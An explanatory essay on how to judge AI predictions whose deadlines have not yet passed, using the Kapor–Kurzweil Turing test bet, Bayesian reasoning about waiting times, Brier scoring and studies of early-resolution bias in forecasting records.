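# Are AI predictions that have not come true yet a fair test of forecasting accuracy?

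## What a dated prediction claims and when it can be judged

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) state what machines will become able to do and, in many cases, by what year. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 such predictions going back to 1950. Ninety-five of these gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. No such machine existed in 2012, but only 15 of the 95 had failed by then, because the dates given in the other 80 had not yet arrived. Most long-range forecasts stay unresolved for most of the period they cover, which makes forecasters hard to grade. For example, a prediction made in 2002 that something will happen by 2029 may be impossible to judge for 27 years.

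### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

In 2002, Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, bet that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose earlier forecasts volunteers have since graded, took the other side. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, made the wager the first entry in Long Bets, its public register of predictions. According to Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. As of April 2026, the bet's page named no winner.

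The test takes its name from the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that judges question machines and humans by text alone. If the judges cannot reliably tell them apart, the machine passes. Turing left open how long the questioning should last and how skilled the judges should be. Kurzweil, in consultation with Kapor, wrote rules for both, which KurzweilAI published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

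A committee of three runs the test. One member represents each bettor, and those two choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", people whom the judges do not know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with the computer and two hours with each foil, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the foils. If a computer passes before the end of 2029, Kurzweil wins; otherwise Kapor does. A session consists of at least three rounds of interviews and votes, but the rules do not specify how many of those rounds the computer must pass.

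Bettors must also publish their reasons, and Long Bets promises a public examination of those reasons once a bet is over. Kapor argued that most of what people know about human experience is tacit and never gets written down, so a machine that learned from books could not fool a determined judge. Kurzweil expected that growing computer power and increasingly detailed brain scans would let engineers copy the brain's methods, after which a machine could acquire general knowledge by reading. The language models that have since come closest to passing the test learned mainly from text, and brain scans contributed little to them. Kurzweil could therefore win the bet by being right about the date, even though his argument was partly wrong.

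### Event, date, probability, criteria

A complete prediction has four parts. The milestone is the predicted event, here a computer passing the test. The deadline is the last date on which it can happen and still count, here 31 December 2029. The resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether it has happened. The fourth part is a probability, which the wager hardly gives.

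*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* explains that Long Bets works at even odds, so a winner doubles the money. A bettor's stake therefore shows only which side of 50% that person is on. Kapor would have placed the same bet whether he was 51% or 99% sure. Others have since estimated the probability. Barnett (2020) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether an AI will complete the wager's test before 2030, and in October 2025 its forecasters put the chance at 85%. In July 2025, traders in the prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* put Kurzweil's chance at 60%. Estimates from different groups at different times would differ anyway, but the market also pays out only when the Long Now Foundation announces a result, so its traders had to allow for the possibility that a machine would be capable of passing and no result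 would be announced.

Without written criteria, Kurzweil's bet would probably have ended in a quarrel by now. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman made headlines for passing a Turing test. Kurzweil, who stood to gain from a pass, found the program lacking and posted a transcript of his conversation with it. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

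The later claims rest on better evidence. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it over the real person 73% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Finnish replication of the idea, judges were right in 17 of 36 completed games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This result is close to guessing and met the researchers' preregistered criterion for a pass.

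Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's original instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the language model for a human.

So whether a machine has passed "the Turing test" depends on which test one means. None of these experiments followed the wager's rules, and five minutes of chat is a much weaker test than two hours with a judge who is trying to catch the machine out. The experiments are good evidence that Kurzweil's chances have improved since 2002, but they do not settle the bet.

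### Which claims can win early

Kurzweil predicts that a machine will pass the test by 2029. One successful session before the deadline would prove him right, but nothing can prove him wrong until the deadline passes. Kapor predicts that no machine will pass before 2030, so the same result would prove him wrong, and he has to wait until the end of 2029 to be proved right. The bet can therefore end early only in Kurzweil's favour, however sound Kapor's judgement was given what anyone knew in 2002.

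Suppose an auditor in 2026 scores only the predictions that events have already settled. All the "by 2029" predictions scored will be successes, and all the "not before 2030" predictions scored will be failures. Neither result is a good measure of the forecasters' skill.

Sceptics often make no-earlier-than forecasts. The roboticist Rodney Brooks includes many in his public list of dated predictions. *banking on the future* (2004) quotes another from Long Bets, in which the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack predicts that no machine will have become conscious by 2050.

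The undated prediction "a machine will pass the Turing test some day" would come true if one machine passed, but no number of years without a pass could refute it, because there is always another year. The philosopher Karl Popper called this kind of claim a strictly existential statement in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. Such a statement asserts that something exists, without limiting where or when. One instance verifies it, but falsifying it would require searching all of space and time, which nobody can do. Popper concluded that such statements, taken alone, fall outside empirical science because no observation can contradict them. The claim "no machine will ever pass" could be refuted by a single pass, but nothing could confirm it.

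*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) builds on Popper and treats every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. On a strict reading, this excludes the claim that machines will do something "some day", because there is never a point at which it can be judged false. Adding a deadline makes it a prediction, but missing the deadline refutes only the dated claim. If no machine passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, Kurzweil loses his bet, but machines could still pass it later.

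### The states of a prediction

A prediction that something will happen by a given date can be in one of five states. Most of the examples below come from two public trackers, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) and The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026).

| State | Milestone | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled on time | Has come | The milestone beat it | An AI reaches the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 |
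| Pending | Has not come | Still ahead | A computer passes the Kapor–Kurzweil test before the end of 2029 |
| Missed | Has not come | Has passed | Herbert Simon in 1965: within twenty years machines will do any work a man can do |
| Fulfilled late | Has come | Passed first | Simon and Allen Newell in 1958: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years (it took until 1997) |
| Undecidable | Nobody can establish whether it has come | Makes no difference | A machine becomes conscious by 2050 |

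People say "it has not happened yet" about three of these. That is true of a pending prediction and of a missed one. People also say it about conscious machines, but they can only report that nobody has shown one to exist. Kurzweil wrote in his case for the bet that no objective test for subjective experience is free of philosophical assumptions. If he is right, Spivack and his opponents could still disagree in 2050 about who won.

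The word "yet" also suggests that the milestone will eventually come. On the day after a deadline, a prediction that will come true late looks the same as one that will never come true. Nobody could have shown in 1969 that Simon and Newell's chess forecast was merely early, because the computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997.

In the first of its two meanings, a "premature" prediction is one that missed its date but whose milestone arrived later. Anyone who calls a prediction premature before the milestone arrives is making a new forecast with no deadline. Someone who defends a missed prediction as "just too early" has therefore replaced it with a claim that can never be proved wrong.

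The word can also describe a verdict that calls a pending prediction right or wrong before the evidence settles it. Temtsin and colleagues use it in nearly this sense when they write that claims of language models passing the test are "premature". The Greek newspaper Ta Nea gave such a verdict in May 2026, when it wrote that Kurzweil's forecast seemed to be coming true with mathematical precision and that the discussion had moved on from whether he was right (*Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;*, 2026, "What form will AI have in 2029?"). A "by" claim can succeed before its deadline, but only when someone meets its criteria, and the article pointed instead to general progress in language and medicine. It would also be premature to call Kurzweil wrong in 2026 because no machine has yet won him the bet.

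Both meanings of "premature" can apply to Turing's own forecast. He expected that by about the year 2000 machines would fool questioners 30% of the time after five minutes. If the five-minute experiment by Jones and Bergen counts, his prediction was premature, because it came true about 25 years late. If only the stricter procedure of Temtsin and colleagues counts, the prediction still hasn't come true, and it is premature to call it a late success.

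### Putting a forecast into numbers

A date alone gives little information about how sure the forecaster was or what they expected in the years before it. A forecast curve, written F(t), shows both by giving the probability that the milestone will have happened by time t. It starts low and can only rise or stay level, because an event that has happened by 2028 has also happened by 2029. In October 2025, the median estimate of forecasters on Metaculus (2022) for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was 10 May 2029, so F(10 May 2029) = 0.5. The curve need not reach 1, and the gap between its highest point and 1 is the probability that the milestone never comes.

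Once an outcome is known, a forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning will score (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225 if Kurzweil wins and (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225 if he loses.

The squaring has a purpose. It makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is

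p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 85% expects a score of 0.1275 by stating 85% and a worse score, 0.15, by stating 100%. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, those expected scores would be 0.255 and 0.15, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. A method for grading unfinished forecasts should not reintroduce that incentive to exaggerate.

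### Three ways to treat the waiting years

One position is that pending predictions should not count. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, listed eleven forecasts in September 2026 but tallied only the five that had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. It still gave three of the other six, including "Turing test passed by 2029", a kind of provisional grade by marking them as on track. Leaving out pending predictions avoids premature verdicts, but it also lets forecasters stay ungraded by choosing distant dates. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of human-level AI cluster 15 to 25 years ahead, and they discuss the suspicion that predictors favor such dates because nobody can refute the predictions within their current careers.

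Others hold that each year without the milestone counts against the forecaster, even before the deadline. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions comes close to this view by listing open forecasts alongside falsified ones under a title that calls them all incorrect, though it does label the open ones as open. The view makes some sense if the forecaster expected the milestone early, but it is much harder to defend if they always expected it in the final year.

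The third position is that only the part of the forecast that covers elapsed time should count. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.30 probability that a machine will pass the Turing test by the end of 2026, and 0.85 by the end of 2029. If no machine has passed by the end of 2026, only the 0.30 can be scored. The next 0.55 covers 2027 through 2029, and the remaining 0.15 covers later dates and the possibility that no machine ever passes. This method needs the forecaster's probabilities for every date, which most forecasters don't provide. Kurzweil's bet, for example, gave only a year and showed that he thought the probability of a pass by then was above 50%.

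## What the absence of an event tells us as time passes

The forecaster who gives a 0.30 probability to a Turing test pass by the end of 2026 also gives a 0.70 probability to no pass. A sceptic who gave a pass only 0.05 would have given no pass 0.95. If the year ends without a pass, that outcome favours the sceptic's forecast, but only by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

In general, a forecaster whose curve is F(t) gives a probability of 1 − F(t) to nothing happening by time t. To compare forecasters A and B after a wait, divide one of these numbers by the other:

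(1 − F_B(t)) / (1 − F_A(t))

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the odds you gave before the wait to B being right rather than A by this ratio. The product is the odds you should give now.

Suppose A and B each think the event's yearly chance stays constant until it happens. A puts that chance at 6.7%, which gives a median of 10 years, and B puts it at 1.7%, which gives a median of 40 years. The last column below is for someone who started out undecided between them.

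| Years without the event | Probability A gave to this | Probability B gave to this | Ratio in favour of B | Belief in B, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 92% | 1.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 50% | 84% | 1.7 | 63% |
| 20 | 25% | 71% | 2.8 | 74% |
| 40 | 6% | 50% | 8 | 89% |

A and B disagree by a factor of four about when the event will happen, but five years without it do little to show who is right. It would take 44 such years for the evidence to favor B by 10 to 1. The event happening early would be much more informative. A gave about three times the probability B did to its happening in the fifth year, so that one success would favor A more strongly than 20 years without the event would favor B.

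The absence of an event by time t can also count against A's forecast only up to a limit. The strongest possible rival on this evidence said the event would never come, and so gave a wait of this length a probability of 1. A gave it a probability of 1 − F(t), so the evidence favors the rival by a ratio of 1/(1 − F(t)), which is 2 to 1 on A's median date. People who remember A's forecast only as a year will probably call it wrong when that date passes, although A thought a decade without the event was as likely as not.

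### When the event may never come

A and B both assume that the event will eventually happen. A forecaster might instead give an 80% chance that it happens within 20 years, with every year equally likely, and a 20% chance that it never happens. Each of those 20 years then starts with a 4% chance.

An event with an 80% chance of happening in the next 20 years, spread evenly over those years, can be represented by 25 equally likely cards, with one for each year and five marked "never". Each year that passes without the event removes one year card. After 10 such years, 10 of the remaining 15 cards are year cards, so the chance that the event ever happens has fallen from 80% to 67%. The chance that it happens in the next year is one in 15, or 6.7%. After 19 years without the event, only one of the remaining six cards is a year card, so the event has a 17% chance of ever happening, all of it in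 the next year.

So the long-term chance falls while the chance for the next year rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, call these two quantities long-term and short-term hope. If there are n equally likely slots, a starting chance L₀ and i failures so far, Bayes' rule gives

long-term hope = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

short-term hope = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

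In one of their examples, a geneticist's dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11 a.m. The geneticist was putting flies to sleep, and a call would let them wake and escape. By 10:30 he thought the dean was less likely to call at all, but he was more nervous about starting another bottle of flies because a call in the next few minutes had become more likely. Both reactions were correct. Someone may be just as consistent who says, after 19 years in which a machine has not done a certain thing, that it probably never will, but that it is more likely to do it next year than it was in any earlier year.

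### How people misjudge a long wait

Falk and her co-authors tested whether people can work this out. They asked 61 students in Massachusetts to imagine looking for a letter that had an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers. The students estimated how likely the letter was to be in the desk, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer, after one, four and seven drawers had turned out to be empty. The right answers are 78%, 67% and 33% for the desk, and 11%, 17% and 33% for the next drawer. A second story with the same structure was about waiting for a late-night bus that might have stopped running.

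Of the 61 students, 35 saw that long-term hope falls and 27 saw that short-term hope rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and nobody produced a correct set of numbers.

Two thirds of the answers came from holding one number fixed. Some students fixed the overall chance: "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others fixed the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 percentage points for every empty one, which gave 70%, 40% and 10% for the desk. Both mistakes are easy to make about technology. An enthusiast who stays exactly as confident after each decade without the event is making the first, and a sceptic who halves the chance because half the time has passed is making the second. In the 20-year example, that sceptic would put the chance at 40% after 10 years, when it should be 67%.

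The researchers then redrew the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that students could see where the missing 20% was. This helped a good deal. In one group, 18 of 54 students got the numbers right, and in a later group of 109, the success rate was 44% for the long-term question and 67% for the short-term one. But when the same students tried the bus problem, none of them solved it. Falk and colleagues suggest that a bus that has stopped running has no visible place in the story, unlike a letter in a locked drawer. A technology that never arrives has no place on a calendar either, so forecasts are probably more like the bus problem than the desk problem.

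These were questionnaire answers, and commenters on *Hope Function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that they showed what people really believe. Someone who claimed the bus still had an even chance at 11:59 might not bet on it, but most people who talk about AI dates have no money on them either.

### Telling "later" from "never"

The 20-year example is artificial because it rules out an arrival after year 20. If all 20 years pass without the event, all the probability assigned to them moves to "never". Most forecasters would also allow for the possibility that the event will still happen, but later than they predicted.

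Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that A's view is right (a median of 10 years), a 40% chance that B's is right (a median of 40 years) and a 20% chance that the event never happens.

| Years without the event | Soon (A) | Later (B) | Never | Comes eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 73% |
| 20 | 17% | 49% | 34% | 66% |
| 40 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 53% |

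After 20 years without the event, belief in A's timescale has fallen by more than half, while belief that the event will happen at some point has fallen only from 80% to 66%. Absence weakens belief in a short timescale well before it does much to weaken belief in the event itself, because someone who expected the event late and someone who never expected it would both have predicted a long period without it. B gave 20 years without the event a probability of 71%, and the person who said "never" gave it 100%, so the absence favors "never" over B by a ratio of only 1.4.

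Those 20 years without the event are therefore far from enough evidence to conclude that it was never going to happen. Waiting longer would help, but slowly. Even after 40 years, "later" and "never" are equally likely. Other evidence, such as a demonstrated obstacle, could show much sooner which is more likely.

### Why the prior and the shape of the curve matter

All of these results depend on what the forecaster believed at the start. An extreme prior prevents learning. In another of Falk's examples, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts hides a pearl. His long-term hope stays at 100% as he smashes them one by one. If he had allowed even a small chance that his theory was wrong, each empty bust would have raised that chance.

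How the forecaster spreads the probability over time matters as much. The forecaster discussed earlier gives the event an 80% chance of ever happening and a 4% chance of happening in the first year. If the 80% is spread evenly over 20 years, then after 19 years without the event, the chance that it ever happens and the chance that it happens in the next year are both 17%. If instead the event, provided it is possible at all, has a constant 5% chance each year with no end date, the starting figures are the same. But after 19 years without the event, the chance that it ever happens is still 60%, and the chance that it happens in the next year has fallen to 3%.

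Seismologists face the same problem when they ask whether a long time without an earthquake means that the next one is near. According to Sornette and Knopoff, in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake*, the answer depends on how quickly the probability of very long waits falls off. If earthquakes occur at a constant rate, the expected remaining wait never changes. It shrinks as time passes if long waits are rarer than a constant rate implies, and grows if they are more common. Sornette and Knopoff also warn that a cutoff in the tail of the distribution can reverse the answer, and that a finite record cannot show whether a cutoff exists. For an AI milestone that has never happened, the record contains no completed waits, so any estimate of the tail rests entirely on the forecaster's judgement.

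Here is a curve with a long tail, for a forecast made in the year 2000:

1 − F(t) = 10 / (10 + t)

The median wait in 2000 is 10 years, so the forecaster names 2010. If nothing has happened by then, the same curve gives a median remaining wait of 20 years, and the forecaster names 2030. If nothing has happened by 2030, the date becomes 2070. Each time, the predicted date moves later by more years than have passed, even though the forecaster is still using the original curve.

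Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has the same chance of happening every year but doesn't know how large that chance is. Each year without the event makes smaller values more credible, so the forecaster can honestly expect a longer wait than before. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) use this argument, among others, to justify a long-tailed curve for the time until researchers have a clear path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person.

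Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applies this idea in the most detail. It counts each year since AI's founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956 as a failed attempt at AGI. In the version Davidson prefers, a forecaster who gives AGI a 1/X chance in the first year should give it a 1/(X + n) chance in the next year after n failures. A 1/100 chance therefore falls to 1/200 after 100 failed years. A forecaster who was more confident in the initial 1/100 would lower it less, and in an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), it falls only to 1/110.

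Davidson thinks that a first-year chance of AGI anywhere between 1/1000 and 1/100 is reasonable. By his formula, a forecaster who started at 1/100 would have given a 60% chance of no AGI in the 65 years to the end of 2020, and one who started at 1/1000 would have given 94%. The 65 years without AGI therefore favour the second forecaster by only 1.6 to 1, although their starting chances differed by a factor of ten. The two forecasters still give very different chances of AGI by 2036, 9% and about 1%. The 65 years are also weak evidence that AGI is impossible. They raise the probability of that from 10% to about 12%, if the first-year chance is otherwise 1/300. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036, and that a very low forecast must come mostly from the forecaster's starting assumptions.

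The years that have passed without AI are strong evidence against forecasts that it would arrive soon. A toy model by Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), quoted in the notes to the online edition of Falk and colleagues, assumes that AI has the same chance of arriving each year. If that chance were 10%, 56 years without AI would have had a probability of 0.3%, but at 1% they would not be surprising. The same 56 years are little help in choosing between an expected wait of 200 years and one of two million.

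When a forecast spreads its probability thinly over a long period, the event's absence in the early years is little evidence against it. Suppose a forecaster puts only 5% on the event happening in the first 20 years. If it doesn't happen in that time, the evidence can favor a rival forecast by a factor of at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, so the forecast has hardly been tested. A scoring rule can penalize the forecaster's caution only if the event happens early.

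### When visible progress outweighs the wait

People who follow AI can see progress before AGI arrives, whereas someone waiting for a bus at night sees only an empty road until the bus appears. Davidson says his calculation suits someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. Epoch AI likewise says the method makes little sense if one knows what fraction of the distance researchers have covered.

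Bayes' rule can include this other evidence as a second ratio. Five years without the event favour B over A by 1.3 to 1. Suppose that in those years researchers also achieve something that was twice as likely under A's view as under B's. The combined evidence then favours A by 2/1.3, or about 1.5 to 1, even though the event has not happened. Because short waits produce small ratios, modest progress can cancel them.

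Forecasters' dates have moved closer during years without the event. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that the Metaculus community expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. Elapsed time cannot explain this shift. If a forecaster originally gave probability F(t) to the event happening by time t, and t passes without the event or any other news, the median should move to the date by which the original forecast gave probability (1 + F(t))/2. That date is never earlier than the original median. The Metaculus forecasters must have responded to something other than the wait, unless the mix of people answering had changed.

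A report of November 2026 shows how strongly a single piece of evidence might favor one forecaster over another. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI itself (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The evidence would favor a rival who had given it a 50% chance over that model by more than 12 to 1, whereas twenty years without the event favored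 B over A by only 2.8 to 1.

That figure holds only if the speed-up is real. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. If there were a 30% chance that METR would report such a speed-up even when the true one was smaller, the rival's advantage would shrink from 12:1 to about 2:1.

People also disagree about whether the usual measures of progress track the milestones they care about. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He finds that the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the best-known projections implied. If he is right, forecasters who changed their dates because of benchmark results gave those results too much weight.

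### Moving a date without having been refuted

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has left an unusually full record of how his AGI forecasts have changed. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his median dates: roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. By the end of 2022 his median was 2027, where it stayed until early 2025, and by January 2026 it had moved later, to December 2030.

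His dates for narrower milestones then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and after the METR report they came to expect that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive at some point in 2027.

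As of November 2026, none of these median dates had passed, so the passage of time had refuted none of the forecasts. The fair test of the revisions is whether each had a good reason, though a critic could read them as a string of excuses.

Some movement needs no new reason, because the original forecast already implies it. The forecaster with an 80% chance spread over 20 years expects the event within 10 years with a probability of 40%. In the other 60% of cases their confidence will drop to 67%. The two possibilities average out to where they began:

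0.40 × 100% + 0.60 × 67% = 80%

If the 10 years are quiet and the forecaster says 67%, they are following the original forecast rather than abandoning it.

If an event has the same chance of happening each year, the median forecast date moves one year later for every year that passes without it, so a larger shift needs another explanation. Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later between January 2025 and January 2026. He attributed the first part of this shift mainly to an argument that two other forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, were developing from benchmark results. He also said that a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, had probably shaped his intuitions.

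Several newspapers made the change look bigger than it was by comparing 2027, which had been the group's modal year (the single most likely one), with a newer median or the output of a new model. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year comes before the median and may still have a fairly low probability. The modal year can therefore pass without the event and provide little evidence against the forecast.

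Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had argued that creativity was the key to how soon AI could improve itself, and at the start of 2026 he said that AI had not yet shown much of it. Later that year he pointed to mathematical results that looked creative and to a new test of research judgement, and moved the year he thought most likely for self-improving AI from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). The test covers experiments and interpreting results, but not choosing the problem, so it may show less than Clark thinks. Even so, he had a clear reason to revise his forecast, because he had said that creativity mattered before he cited this evidence.

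Forecasters can update in the right direction but too late. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi agrees that predicted dates should have moved closer, although he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He complains that many people were only correcting their earlier failure to react, and asks what they had expected to find in a METR report from inside Anthropic. Probability theory supports his complaint, because forecasters who could have guessed what a report would contain should have taken most of it into account already, and changed their forecasts only a little when it was published.

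An earlier forecast also still counts after its date is revised. If METR's estimate proves accurate, the August 2026 figure of less than 4% will count against the model that produced it, even if the new date of 2027 is right.

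## Scoring forecasts before all the outcomes are known

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 AI milestones a 50% chance of happening within ten years. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, and that each milestone has the same chance of happening every year until it does (about 6.7%). An auditor checks the list after five years. Each milestone has a √0.5, or 71%, chance of not having happened by then, so about 29 have happened and 71 have not. No prediction can have failed yet, because every deadline is still five years away.

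The forecaster has made no mistake, but the stated 50% looks wrong whichever way the auditor treats the pending predictions. Grading only the settled predictions gives a hit rate of 100%, which makes 50% look much too cautious, while counting the pending ones as failures gives 29%, which makes it look much too bold.

Both methods also reward forecasters for stating probabilities they don't believe. On the 29 settled predictions, a forecaster who honestly states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who claims 100% gets a perfect 0. If the auditor counts pending predictions as failures, the honest forecaster still scores 0.25, but someone who states 29% for "within ten years" gets a better score of 0.21.

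The auditor can avoid the error by comparing the outcomes so far with what the forecast implied for year five. If the yearly chance is constant, a 50% chance within ten years implies a 29% chance within five, and 29 of the 100 milestones have happened. The same check can expose a bad forecaster before any deadline passes. Under the same assumption, a forecaster who gave each milestone a 90% chance within ten years would have expected about 68 by now, and one who gave each a 10% chance would have expected about five.

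If the milestones are independent, luck will usually move the count by no more than nine in either direction. But AI milestones tend to arrive together, since one advance in training can bring several of them closer, so a surprising count is weaker evidence against the forecasts than that range suggests. The count also tests only calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone who gives every milestone a 29% chance by year five passes this test as easily as someone who knows which 29 will arrive. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that calibration can even penalize useful forecasting.

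### Early arrivals in forecasting records

Grading only the settled predictions can make even a perfect forecaster seem to underestimate how often events happen, as *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) shows. Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each of 100,000 events would happen by its scheduled date, and checked the record at ten points in time. At every check before the last, the events in the settled predictions had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. The forecasts matched the outcomes only once all the scheduled dates had passed.

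He found the same bias in Metaculus data covering 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 yes-or-no questions whose answers were known in August 2024. Only 35 of those questions had a scheduled date after that month. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they did in 2021. Including the 35 questions raised the frequency of events for the same forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

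That is a noticeable shift for 1.7% of the questions to cause. A collection of long-range AI predictions can have far more deadlines that have not yet passed, as Armstrong and Sotala's did in 2012.

Lehmann's remedy is to group predictions by their deadline rather than by the date they settled. An auditor in 2026 should include every prediction with a deadline up to the end of 2025, even those that came true years early, and leave out every prediction with a later deadline, even if it has already come true. For example, a prediction that an AI would reach the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2030 came true in 2025, but auditors should count it only after 2030, together with any "by 2030" predictions that failed.

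According to Lehmann, Metaculus adjusts its public track record for the bias, though he doesn't describe how. Informal checks are more prone to this bias. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices with outcomes for resolved yes-or-no markets on the site Manifold. Such a sample leaves out slow events unless the analyst also removes markets whose scheduled closing date has not yet passed. Two of the paper's three price snapshots, at the midpoint of a market's life and three days before its end, also depend on the resolution date, which traders often could not have known at the time.

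Grouping forecasts by deadline can mean a very long wait. In 2008, the U.S. Geological Survey published forecasts of California earthquakes for the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The forecast seems too low if we look only at the earthquakes that have happened, and nobody can grade the 30-year probabilities until 2038.

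Lehmann would have preferred a separate probability for each year. Without one, an analyst can assume that the yearly risk is constant, so 10% over 30 years becomes about 4% over the first 11. The analyst can then test that smaller figure against the earthquakes up to 2019 across all the areas in the forecast, but this also tests the assumption of constant risk.

### The temptation to predict early

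Settling a prediction as soon as its event happens can also change what people forecast. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, consider forecasters who would rather have a reward now than later. If an event can happen before the deadline but can't be ruled out until then, these forecasters may be rewarded sooner for a high forecast than for a low one.

Let p be the probability that the event happens by the deadline and e the part of that probability that falls early. Suppose the forecaster values an early reward at 1 + r times a late one. Under the Brier score, this person does best by stating

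(p + er) / (1 + er)

which is higher than p whenever e and r are above zero. For the 100 milestones, p is 0.50 and e is 0.29, if "early" means the first five years. A forecaster who values early rewards half as much again as late ones (r = 0.5) does best by stating 56%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this effect in the forecasts of 202 active Metaculus users. They kept only questions whose scheduled dates had passed, so early-resolution bias could not distort the result. Some questions had a fixed date, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election. On these questions, events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time. On questions where the event could happen at any moment before the deadline, events given the same chance happened only 17.1% of the time. The difference remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two kinds of question and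 balanced the topics.

Impatience seems to push forecasts up, while early-resolution bias makes them look too low. These effects could partly cancel, leading an auditor who ignores both to conclude that distorted forecasts are accurate.

People might be overestimating how often dramatic things happen rather than being impatient. Hoga and Lehmann point out that forecasts were too low on a small set of questions about whether something would *not* happen, and they think a cognitive bias is unlikely to produce that pattern. The pattern does count against a general habit of favoring "yes", but it is consistent with overestimating dramatic events, because someone who overrates the chance of an event will also underrate the chance that it doesn't happen. The median forecast horizon was only 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect over longer periods, but their data cannot show it.

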